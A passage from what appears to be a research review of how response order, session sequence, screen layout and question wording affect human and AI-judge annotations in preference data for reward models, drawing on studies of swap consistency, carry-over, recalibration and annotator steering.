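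However, the winner was unstable even among people using the same mode. For 30 of the prompts, the researchers repeatedly split the readers into two random halves and compared the winners. The halves agreed 54% of the time, compared with 56% for listeners. Two complete groups of readers would probably have agreed more often, because half a group gives noisier averages and people agreed less about these 30 prompts than about the full 100. Even so, the figure of 53 is weak evidence that speech changes which response wins.

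Other results are stronger evidence of a mode effect. Speech did not favour either response overall, but a model fitted the ratings significantly better when it let the effect of speech vary by prompt. The average gap at which listeners declared a winner was 27.9 points, which was smaller than for readers. Longer responses got higher ratings in both modes, but the effect was slightly larger among readers, perhaps because they can see at a glance how long a response is.

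One prompt asked for an interesting fact about fishes. Readers gave a response with three facts 82 points and a response with one fact 48, while listeners gave them 58 and 91. The researchers picked this example because it showed the largest disagreement of the 100, so it is not typical.

### Showing the same pair twice

A common check for position effects is to show a pair again with the responses swapped. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) used this check in a study of 30 models and ten Indian languages. Workers compared responses on their phones and could choose A, B or a tie. Each pair received three judgements, and the researchers took the majority. They repeated about 10% of the pairs, roughly 2,000, with the responses swapped. On average, the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time, and the paper concludes that position bias was very low.

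Several features of the study favour a high figure. The majority verdict of three people is steadier than one person's, and a tie that stays a tie counts as consistent. Many pairs probably also had one clearly better response, because the models ranged from GPT-4o to small ones with no special training in Indian languages. Still, if fewer than 10% of verdicts change, moving a response from second place to first can't change its win rate by more than ten percentage points.

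Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, ran a similar test with 75 crowdworkers. The 750 pairs described in the paper were 375 different pairs, each shown in both orders. Every worker judged 15 pairs twice within a single task, once with System A's answer first and once with System B's first. On average, a worker chose the answer in the same position both times for 20% of the pairs.

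The 20% figure covers only one position, whichever workers chose both times more often. Someone tossing a coin would choose the response shown first both times for 25% of pairs, and the response shown second both times for another 25%. Without the other position's figure, we can't tell whether the workers favoured one position. If it is also 20%, they were inconsistent on 40% of pairs but favoured neither position. If it is zero, a response's position changed how often it won by 20 percentage points.

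### Why swap consistency is a poor measure of a position effect

A person who sees the same pair in the same order a week later will sometimes choose differently, because attention wanders and many choices are close. A swap test counts these changes along with any that the swap itself caused. To separate them, researchers also need repeats in the same order.

Suppose an annotator chooses response A with probability p when A comes first and q when A comes second, and judges each showing afresh. Averaged over the two orders, the chance that two judgements agree is

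same order: ½[p² + (1 − p)² + q² + (1 − q)²]

swapped: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (p − q)², the square of the position effect. The table gives four examples.

| Chooses A when A is first | Chooses A when A is second | Agreement, same order | Agreement, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 70% | 63% | 62% |
| 90% | 60% | 67% | 58% |
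| 95% | 95% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

In the second row, a position effect of ten percentage points lowers agreement by only one point. Agreement depends far more on whether the pair is close or clear, as the first and last rows show. An annotator who gives the same answer 62% of the time after a swap may have no position effect. Real annotators also remember some of their earlier choices, which raises both kinds of agreement, so comparing the two is more informative than looking at either alone.

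How much people's choices vary without a swap depends on the task. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot responses side by side and judged the same stored pairs again three days later. They again preferred a response they had first called "much better" 73.9% of the time, and one they had called "slightly better" in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%). Both figures are well below the 90% that Watts and colleagues found after swapping the responses. The sample is tiny and the tasks differ, but the contrast shows that a consistency rate measured after a swap means little without a no-swap baseline from the same task.

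Researchers can measure the average lean towards one position without repeating any comparisons. If they randomise the order, they can count how often the first and second responses win, because ordinary inconsistency favours neither position. Detecting a lean of five percentage points takes about 3,000 comparisons, which is a small number for a preference dataset.

Unless the order of responses is randomised, counting how often annotators prefer each position can't show whether position affected their choices. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an open preference dataset, annotators favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points. The paper suggests that the later response may have made a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, which would not be a position effect.

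*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) provides only weak evidence that order doesn't affect people's preferences. It reports that people preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time in data with randomised positions. But if the researchers shuffled the responses after people had judged them, the result would be 50% however strongly people favoured one position. The paper's wording fits that reading at least as well as it fits shuffling before judgement.

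### Why the direction may depend on the layout

The layout determines what an annotator reads first and how easily they can go back, so the favoured position may differ between layouts.

When two responses are shown side by side, an annotator who reads from left to right will probably start with the left one. An annotator who is satisficing can then settle for that response and skim the other. A careful annotator can go back and forth between the two, comparing one paragraph or fact at a time, which should weaken any advantage of coming first.

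When the responses arrive one after the other, the second is fresher in memory when the annotator chooses, as the last option is in a telephone interview. The annotator may also rate the first response cautiously, leaving room on the scale in case the next is better, and then have less reason to hold back on the second. Either effect would favor the second response, as Broukhim and colleagues found. Their listeners had to play each response in full, and in 23% of trials they returned to the first after hearing the second, apparently because many needed to refresh their memory.

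Broukhim and colleagues found a similar advantage for the second response in text and speech, and they conclude that it comes from sequential presentation in general. That is plausible, but they had no group that saw the responses side by side. An experiment would have to randomise both layout and order to show that layout changes which position has the advantage.

A layout can also make one choice easier to express. *Copilot Arena* (2025) collects programmers' choices between two code completions, stacked one above the other in their editor. The top completion comes first in reading order and is also easier to accept, because it takes only the tab key, while the bottom one takes shift and tab together. The developers randomise the order, which keeps the layout from favouring either model, but if programmers chose the top completion more often, it would be unclear whether reading order or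 the easier key press was the cause.

### How AI judges compare

AI models that compare responses in place of annotators often show much larger position effects than the human studies suggest. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), AI judges compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. The human edit won 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. Repeated runs in the same order were highly consistent, so random variation can't explain the 35-point gap.

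A swap test is easier to interpret for an AI judge than for a person, because the AI judge's answers vary less when the same comparison is repeated. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that the model it tested picked the same winner 98.6% of the time when 493 comparisons were repeated unchanged. Swapping the items changed the winner in 8.8% of comparisons in one study and 8.5% in another, so order caused most of those changes.

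In the first of those studies, the model chose the second item more often. In the other, it favoured neither position much on average, even though swapping the order changed the winner about as often. Order can therefore decide individual comparisons without favouring either position overall, and this effect would not show up in a count of how often each position wins. The same could be true when people make the comparisons.

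Most judges favour one position, but not all favour the same one. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), the judges chose whichever response was shown first in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever was shown second for 4.2%. They gave the same verdict in both orders for only 64.8%, and most of the other 16.0% were presumably a tie in one order and a win in the other. In *Automated Concept Discovery*, all three judges favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on responses containing advertising, and only GPT-5.4 had no detectable lean in either of two conditions.

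More capable models still show position effects. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to tell an original research proposal from a copy with a planted flaw. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly, its explanation identified the flaw 92.0% of the time, yet its position effect was among the most visible in the study. Even when models chose correctly in both orders, the order often changed their confidence.

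Few studies give people and AI judges the same pairs of responses, so it is uncertain how much the two differ in their sensitivity to order. Watts and colleagues gave both the same pairs, and their GPT-4 judge was also more than 90% consistent when the order was swapped. On those pairs, at least, the AI judge was no more sensitive to order than the workers were.

### Close pairs and clear pairs

Many people expect order to matter mainly when two responses are nearly equal. The ratings that Broukhim and colleagues collected can be used to test this roughly for human raters. On 30 of their prompts, readers' ratings had a standard deviation of about 22 points, after allowing for differences between responses and between generous and strict raters. If this noise is normally distributed and independent for the two responses, the gap between two ratings has a standard deviation of about 31 points.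 Being shown second raises a response's lead over the other by 3.1 points, and being shown first lowers it by the same amount.

For two equally good responses, this gives the second a 54% chance of the higher rating. A response that is truly 20 points better gets the higher rating 77% of the time when shown second and 71% when shown first. With a true lead of 40 points, the figures are 92% and 89%. The effect therefore shrinks only slowly as the responses move apart, and is nearly as large for a moderate lead as for none.

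Order can change which response most people prefer only if the true lead is under about three points. So if only the winner matters, as Sun and Shen argue for reward models, the expectation is right.

This calculation assumes that order shifts every rating by the same amount, but the shift might be larger for close pairs. Lower swap consistency on close pairs wouldn't prove that, because people are less consistent on them anyway, as the drop from 73.9% to 58.6% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests. Broukhim and colleagues randomised the order and have about nine ratings of every response, so one could test this more directly with their data by estimating how much being shown first lowers a response's rating, separately for pairs with small and large gaps between their average ratings.

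Evidence from AI judges gives little support to the expectation that order matters more when two responses are close. In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had seven models compare translations from English into Chinese. The models gave the same verdict about 66% of the time when the order of the translations was swapped. The researchers called a pair easy if all three human annotators had agreed on it and hard if only two had. The models were not systematically less consistent on hard pairs, and some were more consistent. However, human disagreement about a pair doesn't necessarily mean that a model would rate the two translations as close.

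*AgentLens* (2026) compared AI reviews of two closely matched coding agents and of two very unequal ones, with each pair presented in both orders. The effect of order was small for both pairs. With only one pair of each kind, the check could easily have missed a difference in the order effect between close and clear comparisons.

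## Studies of how earlier items affect later judgements in a session

An annotator's judgement of a pair may depend on the pairs judged earlier in the session as well as on the order within the pair. Nearly all the direct evidence on such sequence effects comes from labelling tasks other than preference comparison, such as rating translations or marking tweets as hateful.

Four processes can make a judgement depend on its place in the session. In carry-over, one item shifts the judgement of the next. In recalibration, annotators adjust what they count as good or bad as they see more material. Fatigue reduces their effort, and learning improves their grasp of the task. These processes can look alike in the data. If ratings fall during a session, annotators may be tired, may have raised their standards after some excellent items, or may have learned to spot mistakes.

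### Carry-over from the previous item

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for carry-over in four existing sets of labels from crowdworkers. They used autocorrelation, which measures how closely each judgement is related to the one before it. Two neighbouring items may get similar scores simply because they are similar in quality, so the regression also includes an expert's judgement of the current item:

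score = b₀ + b₁ × previous score + b₂ × expert score + noise

If workers respond only to the item in front of them, b₁ should be zero. A positive b₁ means scores are pulled towards the previous score, which is assimilation. A negative b₁ could be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, the feeling that after several answers of one kind the other kind is due.

| Task | Answer | b₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | yes or no | −0.19 |
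| Which of two events happened first? | one of two | −0.51 |
| How strongly does a headline express an emotion? | mostly 0 to 100 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| How much of the meaning does a translation keep? | 0 to 100 | +0.03 |

The top two figures come from a logistic regression and can't be compared directly with the others. Suppose a worker would say "yes" to an item half the time if their previous answer was "no". If their previous answer was "yes", a coefficient of −0.19 lowers that to about 45%, and one of −0.51 to about 37%. Both figures exclude workers who gave the same answer throughout. With those workers included, neither effect was statistically significant, because long runs of one answer hide a tendency to alternate.

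The headline task showed no clear effect among workers whose scores tracked the experts'. Mathur and colleagues suggest this is because workers gave six other ratings between one rating of an emotion, such as anger, and the next. There may also have been too little data to detect an effect, with only 1,000 ratings per emotion.

The translation result is the most relevant to ratings of chatbot responses. For each standard deviation that the previous score was above a worker's average, the next score was 0.03 standard deviations higher. If a worker's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is less than one point. Among workers who failed the quality checks, the increase (b₁) was 0.19 standard deviations.

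Mathur and colleagues also compared the scores of translations that followed a high-scoring one with the scores of those that followed a low-scoring one. The gap was 0.18 standard deviations, or 4.5 points for the same worker, whereas the regression implies a gap of about 1.6 points. The larger estimate doesn't adjust for the quality of the translations. All workers saw each set of 100 in the same order, so a few chance runs of good translations could have inflated the gap. The regression adjusts for quality, but it measures quality by the average score from workers who had seen that same order. Any shift those workers shared is already in the average, so the regression may miss part of the effect.

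Because the order was the same for every worker, averaging 15 workers' scores for each translation only reduced the gap from 0.18 to 0.12. The researchers expected little harm to rankings of whole translation systems, since each system's output followed good and bad translations about equally often. But scores for individual translations stayed biased, and developers use those scores to train automatic metrics, much as they use preference data to train reward models. Giving each worker a different random order would turn the shared bias into noise that averages out.

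Assimilation in these ratings is a little surprising, because the inclusion/exclusion model predicts contrast for something as specific as a single translation. But these workers had a slider and almost no instructions, so they may have used their last score as a starting point. Among good workers, the effect (b₁) fell from 0.044 in the first third of the session to 0.015 in the last third, which fits the idea that they relied less on the last score once they knew the scale.

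Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, found a similar effect with a different method. They used quality checks in which annotators scored identical translations twice, once after the original preceding sentences and once after versions that the organisers had deliberately damaged. Scores tended to be slightly lower after the damaged sentences. The preceding sentences belonged to the same document, so annotators had some reason to treat them as part of what they were judging.

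One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) described the opposite effect, contrast. Annotators rated texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). In an interview, this annotator said that after several subjective texts in a row, they may have started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. This is one person's impression, but each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so a regression on the previous text's score could test it.

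Earlier items can also contain information that annotators ought to use. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019) had workers rate the emotion in short clips of speech. Some heard clips from different speakers in random order, and others heard each speaker's clips in the order they were spoken. The average rating of how positive the speaker felt hardly differed between random order (5.26) and the original order (5.37). Ratings in the original order were closer to the speakers' own reports of their feelings. But workers agreed with one another slightly more in random order, so high agreement is a poor guide to which order gives better labels.

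### Recalibration of the scale

Carry-over concerns the last item or two, but annotators also form an impression of the whole range. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, studied this with circles of different sizes. Workers saw the circles one at a time, without being able to go back, and placed each in a decile, from the smallest 10% to the largest 10% of all the circles in the session. Because a circle's size is easy to see, errors come mostly from memory and from not knowing what will come next.

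In one experiment, 240 workers judged five circles, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The circles' average scores were close together when they were shown first and more spread out when they were shown later. The two smallest circles scored lower the later they appeared, and the largest scored somewhat higher. Workers apparently avoided extreme scores early in case a more extreme circle was still to come.

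Another experiment varied which circles workers saw first. One group of 25 judged the five smallest of ten circles and then the five largest. A second group of 25 judged the five largest twice. On a scale from 1 to 10, the first group gave the five largest circles an average rating of 8.99, while the second group gave them 6.78 the second time.

The 2.2-point gap is large for a ten-point scale, but most of it follows from the instructions, which asked workers to compare each circle with the others in the session. The correct average for the last five circles was therefore 8 for the group that had seen small circles and about 5.5 for the group that had seen only large ones. Workers in the second group gave those five circles an average of 7.94 the first time and 6.78 the second, so their scores became more accurate as they recalibrated. The experiment shows how quickly people adjust a relative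 scale, but it is weaker evidence about annotators whose instructions define what each score means.

Recalibration causes errors when early and late scores are compared. In a third experiment, 50 workers saw a tiny circle, three large ones, and then a circle slightly larger than the first. Only ten rated the last circle higher than the first. Of the 25 who remembered that the last circle was larger, 16 still didn't rate it higher.

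Wang and Pananjady propose a simple model of this behaviour and a correction based on it. If an item is the r-th smallest of the t items seen so far, its score is r/(t + 1). The first item always gets 1/2, because there is nothing to compare it with. In the third experiment, the model gives the five circles scores of 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.33, so the last circle wrongly appears smallest.

The correction converts each score back to a rank. A score of 0.33 for the fifth circle is 2/6, so the circle is the second smallest of five, and the algorithm places it just above the smallest of the earlier four. Repeating this for every item recovers the true order if people follow the model without noise. For experienced evaluators, the algorithm assumes that they have already seen some number of items, and the larger that number, the less the correction changes the scores.

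The correction gave better rankings than the raw scores in the third experiment, and also in the second when it was calculated as if workers had already seen five or ten items. In the first experiment, where workers saw the circles in every possible order, it tended to over-correct, and the raw scores did well. The correction is therefore most useful when the order of items in a session is lopsided, which is usually not the case in a random queue of preference tasks. Annotators who have judged thousands of responses should also need less correction than workers who have seen four circles.

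Recalibration may still matter for new annotators, and the opening items can be chosen to limit it. Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024), in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, had 1,640 people rate the sentiment of product and hotel reviews from 1 to 5, across 17 conditions. Some people saw the two most negative reviews first, and others the three most positive. The opening reviews affected the accuracy of later ratings, and starting with three carefully chosen reviews led to a lower average error than starting with three random ones or none. The researchers measured error against average ratings from people who had seen the reviews in random orders, so that no single order would bias the standard.

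### Changes over a longer session

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) studied tweets that annotators had labelled in random order in an experiment with five versions of the labelling screen (*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*). Annotators marked fewer tweets as hate speech or offensive language later in the session. Because the order was random, late tweets were no milder on average than early ones, so the decline must have come from the annotators.

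Random order doesn't reveal the cause of the fall, because by the fortieth tweet an annotator has worked longer, practised more and read more hateful material than by the fifth. Mild insults may look harmless after vicious ones, which would be contrast or recalibration. Tired annotators may find "no" the easier answer. Annotators may also have learned to tell rudeness from hate speech. The cause affects how developers should use the data, since learning would make the late labels more trustworthy and fatigue would make them less so.

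A much longer project had a steeper decline, though in agreement between annotators rather than in the labels themselves. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement between the students, on a measure that corrects for chance and equals 1 when everyone agrees, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last.

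Abdulmumin and colleagues looked for signs of what they call autopilot, when an annotator repeats a label without thinking. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. A change in how often the students used each label could account for this increase, even if they were paying full attention. In a random sequence, someone who uses three labels equally often will produce runs that average 1.5, while someone who uses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time will average 1.85.

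Faster labelling did not explain the fall in agreement either. The typical time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds to under nine, but most of that drop came before agreement fell sharply. The three students also spent about as long on tweets they all labelled the same as on tweets they all labelled differently.

The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the three students labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues point out that the students spread out their work more as coursework deadlines approached. But all three labelled the same tweet within a minute of one another 901 times, so they were probably working side by side and may have discussed their answers. If so, agreement in the early batches was inflated, and part of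 the decline reflects the students working more independently.

A jump between sessions can look like gradual drift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked sentences from research papers as annoying or not. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat within each of two batches but higher in the second, which was labelled on a different day, so the rate seemed to rise over the whole task. For one group of recent papers, it went from 5.6% to 10.0%. Fatigue within a session can't explain this pattern, but a change in mood or standards between days could.

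### Designs that tell the causes apart

To separate the four causes, researchers have to vary what annotators have seen independently of how long they have worked.

| Cause | How to isolate it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Carry-over | Change only the item immediately before a fixed test item | The effect fades after an item or two |
| Recalibration | Give groups different opening items, then the same later items | The groups still differ many items later |
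| Fatigue | Mix in items with known answers and assign breaks at random | Accuracy falls, then recovers after a break |
| Learning | Mix in items with known answers and assign breaks at random | Accuracy rises and stays up after a break |

Suppose two groups of annotators rate the same middling response in twentieth place. One group saw a superb response in nineteenth place, and the other saw it in tenth place. Both groups have worked equally long and seen the same items, so fatigue and learning can't explain a difference between their ratings. If the superb response changes the rating only when it comes immediately before, the cause is carry-over. Detecting recalibration requires a third group that saw an ordinary response in place of the superb one. If the first two groups' ratings differ from the third's by the same amount, annotators have changed their standard.

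Autocorrelation is less decisive evidence that one item affects the next, because an annotator who is generous for half the session and harsh for the other half will give neighbouring items similar scores anyway. Controlling for position removes only trends that all annotators share. A better regression replaces the annotator's previous score with an expert's score for the previous item. The annotator's mood can't change the expert's score, and in a random queue the previous item's quality is random. The gambler's fallacy depends on the annotator's own last answer, so comparing the two regressions could help distinguish it from contrast.

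Items with known answers show whether a change in someone's judgements is an improvement. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows individual people through CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which people sorted small photographs into ten classes with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at the start, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers chose these people because their accuracy changed so clearly. They aren't typical, but they show that learning and fatigue can occur in the same session and that a flat average can hide both.

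Preference judgements rarely have known answers, so the closest substitute is a pair in which one response is a copy of the other with a planted mistake. Hidden repeats can also help, because an annotator whose standards have shifted should change more answers in one direction than the other. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, one annotator changed three of 80 repeated labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, so there is no sign of a shift.

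### What is known about comparisons of model responses

No published experiment appears to have tested whether judging one pair of chatbot responses changes the choice made on the next. The closest studies look for a trend over the session. Broukhim and colleagues found no general drift in ratings over 20 trials. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), participants chose between a model's reply and a human's reply at each of 23 turns in a dialogue. The share who preferred the model's reply showed no significant trend, but it varied between 5% and 68% from turn to turn, so a moderate drift would have been hard to detect. The content also changed with each turn, so a trend could have come from the replies themselves.

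Other researchers have tracked how quickly people work, which is easier to record than whether their standards have changed. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), researchers looked for fatigue by tracking how long annotators spent on each of 60 pairs of stories. They kept one unusually fast annotator partly because that person's pace was steady. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people chose which of two social media posts a moderator should review first. Their average time fell from 31.7 seconds on the first pair to 13.2 on the fifteenth. The researchers attributed this to learning, but people who had stopped reading carefully would also have sped up. The Setswana study is another reason for caution, since it found no clear connection between speed and agreement.

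Pairwise comparisons should be less exposed than ratings to some sequence effects. If a superb response makes everything after it look one point worse, both responses in the next pair lose a point and the choice stays the same. The gambler's fallacy could make someone who has chosen the left response four times in a row lean towards the right one, but if the software randomises the sides, this only adds noise. Effects that change what the annotator looks for don't cancel out. For example, an annotator who has just found an invented reference may check facts more closely in the next pair, which lowers their opinion only of a response that contains a mistake.

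Developers often randomise the order of comparisons, though not always separately for each person. In *SIPO* (2025), a paper on a method for training image generators on human preferences, annotators worked in groups on 200 comparisons. The researchers shuffled the order separately for each group and took a majority vote. If everyone in a group saw the same order, they shared any sequence effects, and the vote would have preserved those effects, much as averaging did in the translation data.

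Most existing preference datasets lack the records needed to measure how earlier items affect later judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stress during annotation may shift what annotators reward, and propose tests of this but have no data yet. They note that preference datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify the annotator, and usually don't record what the person had seen before, how long they had worked or when they took breaks. Calculating even a simple autocorrelation requires at least the annotator's identity and the order of their judgements.

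## Experiments that changed the wording, layout or stated purpose of the task

Annotators' answers can also depend on the instrument, meaning the instructions, question, answer options and screen layout. Researchers test this with split ballots, as survey methodologists do. Hardly any of these experiments used chatbot responses, so their relevance to preference data depends on how closely their tasks resemble choosing the more helpful or less harmful response.

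### Five versions of one labelling screen

The most thorough experiment on layout is in *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the screen and collected three labels per tweet in each version. All annotators read the same definitions and examples, and each labelled up to 50 tweets.

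Version A showed the tweet with three options on one screen: hate speech, offensive language or neither. Annotators could select both hate speech and offensive language. Versions B and C used two screens per tweet and asked one question on each. In versions D and E, annotators answered one question for all their tweets, then went through the same tweets again to answer the other.

| Version | Order of the questions | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hateful |
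|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| B | Hateful, then offensive, for each tweet | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| C | Offensive, then hateful, for each tweet | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| D | All tweets for hateful, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| E | All tweets for offensive, then all for hateful | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

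Annotators used each label least often when both were on the same screen. Kern and colleagues suggest that some people were satisficing by ticking one box and moving on. The "hate speech" button came first, and use of the "offensive" label fell more than use of the "hateful" one, which fits that explanation. But seeing the labels together may also have made people focus on the difference between them and pick the better fit. The researchers didn't test the single screen with the buttons reversed, so they couldn't separate the two explanations.

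In versions D and E, annotators applied each label more often when it came in the first round, by 4.6 points for offensive language and 1.7 points for hate speech. This fits the decline over a session that a later analysis of the same experiment found. The paper also reports a significant effect of question order between versions B and C, where the share of hateful labels differed by 1.4 points. This effect is less certain because the difference is only about two standard errors in a simple comparison of the two shares, and labels from the same annotator aren't independent.

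The direction of a layout effect is hard to predict. Kern and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people labelled 40.0% of tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen, and about 34% or 35% when they were on separate screens. Splitting the task lowered the share of offensive labels in that experiment but raised it in the later one.

### What the models learned from each screen

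Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of models on each version's labels for 2,250 of the tweets. The models were all versions of BERT, an early language model with about 110 million parameters. The accuracy figures in the table are balanced accuracies on the other 750 tweets, with labels from all five versions pooled. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on "yes" labels and the accuracy on "no" labels, so guessing would score 50%.

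The choice of screen changed accuracy by up to 3.0 points for offensive language and 2.3 points for hate speech. Models did not do better on test labels from the version they were trained on, which suggests that they had not mainly learned the peculiarities of their own screen. The model trained on version A was the least accurate for offensive language whichever version supplied the test labels.

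The models differed more than their accuracy scores suggest. The paper also measures agreement, corrected for chance. For offensive language, agreement among the majority labels from versions B to E was 0.70 to 0.74, and their agreement with those from version A was 0.63 to 0.66. Agreement among the predictions of the models trained on versions B to E was 0.86 to 0.90, but their agreement with the model trained on version A was only 0.68 to 0.75.

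Training therefore seems to have averaged out much of the random disagreement between annotators, while the shift shared by everyone who used the single screen remained. For hate speech, no version stood apart in this way. Agreement was 0.48 to 0.60 between the majority labels and 0.75 to 0.84 between the models' predictions. A layout effect can therefore carry over to the trained model, but it doesn't always.

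These are framing effects in a broad sense, since annotators judged the same tweets by the same definitions and only the presentation changed. The results should apply best to yes-or-no checks, such as whether a response contains violent content, which OpenAI's annotators recorded for each InstructGPT response. They apply less well to pairwise comparisons, because a layout that makes annotators less likely to call anything offensive affects both responses alike.

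A closer counterpart would be a screen that asks, side by side, which response is more helpful and which is less harmful. Annotators might then look for a trade-off and label one response more helpful and the other less harmful. The tweet experiment is a reason to test for this, but it can't show how often it happens.

### Steering choices towards a formula

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to influence people to choose as a given formula assumes, whereas most work on reward models tries to find a formula that describes how people choose. Their participants compared paths that a vehicle took through a grid rather than texts.

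Participants first learned how the vehicle scored points. In one of the paper's examples, each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one, and reaching the goal adds 50. A person could sensibly compare paths by either of two measures. Partial return, as the paper calls it, is the total number of points collected along a path. Regret is how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. Either measure can replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry model.

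Partial return and regret can strongly favour different paths. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 40 points. In three moves, path one collects two coins but ends 13 moves from the goal, while path two collects nothing and ends seven moves away. Path one earns −1 point and path two −3, so partial return favours path one by two points, and the formula gives it an 88% chance of being chosen. But the best total still possible is 36 after path one and 40 after path two, so regret favours path two by four points, and the formula gives that path a 98% chance.

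Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared three kinds of intervention with control groups. To measure how closely choices followed a formula, they calculated the loss used to train reward models.

| Intervention | People per group | Effect when steering towards partial return | Effect when steering towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each path's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
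| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Teach it in one game, then collect choices in another | 10 | Significant | No clear difference |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small but significant | Not significant |

Many people evidently used the figures shown on the screen, although the researchers hadn't told them to. The figures implied which path to choose, so this is close to anchoring, in which a value that people see first pulls their judgement towards it. Showing such figures isn't a practical way to collect preference data, because a developer who already knew the correct scores wouldn't need annotators.

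Training had a strong effect too, although the researchers also changed the question to suit each trained group. But when people learned about regret in one game and then made choices in another, the training did not bring their choices closer to the regret formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the calculations tired them out. That group reported more trouble focusing than the people who had learned to count points.

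The experiment most relevant to preference collection changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and their choices moved slightly towards partial return. A third group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and their shift towards regret was too small to distinguish from chance.

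A follow-up added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers hoped this question would make people consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up. The group's choices moved in that direction, but not significantly. Their choices also moved towards regret, which the researchers had not intended, and that shift was significant.

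These results are tentative because each group had only nine or ten people. The tests compare individual choices, and each person made dozens of them, so one or two unusual participants could account for a small shift.

### Does steering correct an error or create one?

Developers steer people's choices to learn better rewards, but a closer fit to the formula doesn't guarantee a better reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained reward functions on each group's choices and checked how well a vehicle guided by them would do. Changing the question led to near-optimal driving more often than the neutral question did in the game without tunnels. Teaching people to count points led to comparatively poor driving, even though their choices followed the formula much more closely. The paper attributes this to a difficulty in recovering rewards from partial returns.

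The argument for steering is that a question such as "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous. One person may compare the paths by points and another by the driving, even though both want the vehicle to do the same thing. If the reward model is fitted on the assumption that everyone compared points, its estimate of what the second person wants will be wrong. A more specific question removes that error without changing what anyone values.

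One argument against teaching people to follow a formula is that they may have good reasons for not following it. In the experiment with two games, untrained people's choices followed regret more closely than trained people's choices followed partial return. Developers could use the formula that people already follow instead of teaching them another. The experiment also can't show whether steering distorts people's values, because the researchers supplied the values by teaching everyone the same scoring rules, whereas annotators who judge chatbot responses bring their own.

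Steering annotators seems to correct an error when it removes an influence that nobody wants in the reward model. For example, developers can tell annotators to reread both responses before choosing, so that the order matters less. Steering creates an error when it narrows what annotators judge. If the instructions say to choose the response with fewer factual mistakes, choices will become more consistent, but the reward model will learn less about clarity and tone. The reward model could fit the choices better in both cases, so developers need another check, such as whether people who use the resulting model prefer its responses.

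Few of these wording changes produce framing effects in the strict sense, which requires both wordings to mean the same thing. "Forbid" and "not allow" describe the same policy, but "better immediate outcomes" and "better decision-making" refer to different things.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the differences between their formulas largely disappear when people judge a single response. The differences could matter more when annotators compare how two AI agents handled a long task. Suppose one agent deletes a folder without checking whether anyone needs it, and luckily nobody does. The other makes a backup first and runs out of time. The first agent got the better outcome despite making worse decisions, so the wording of the question could determine which agent an annotator prefers.

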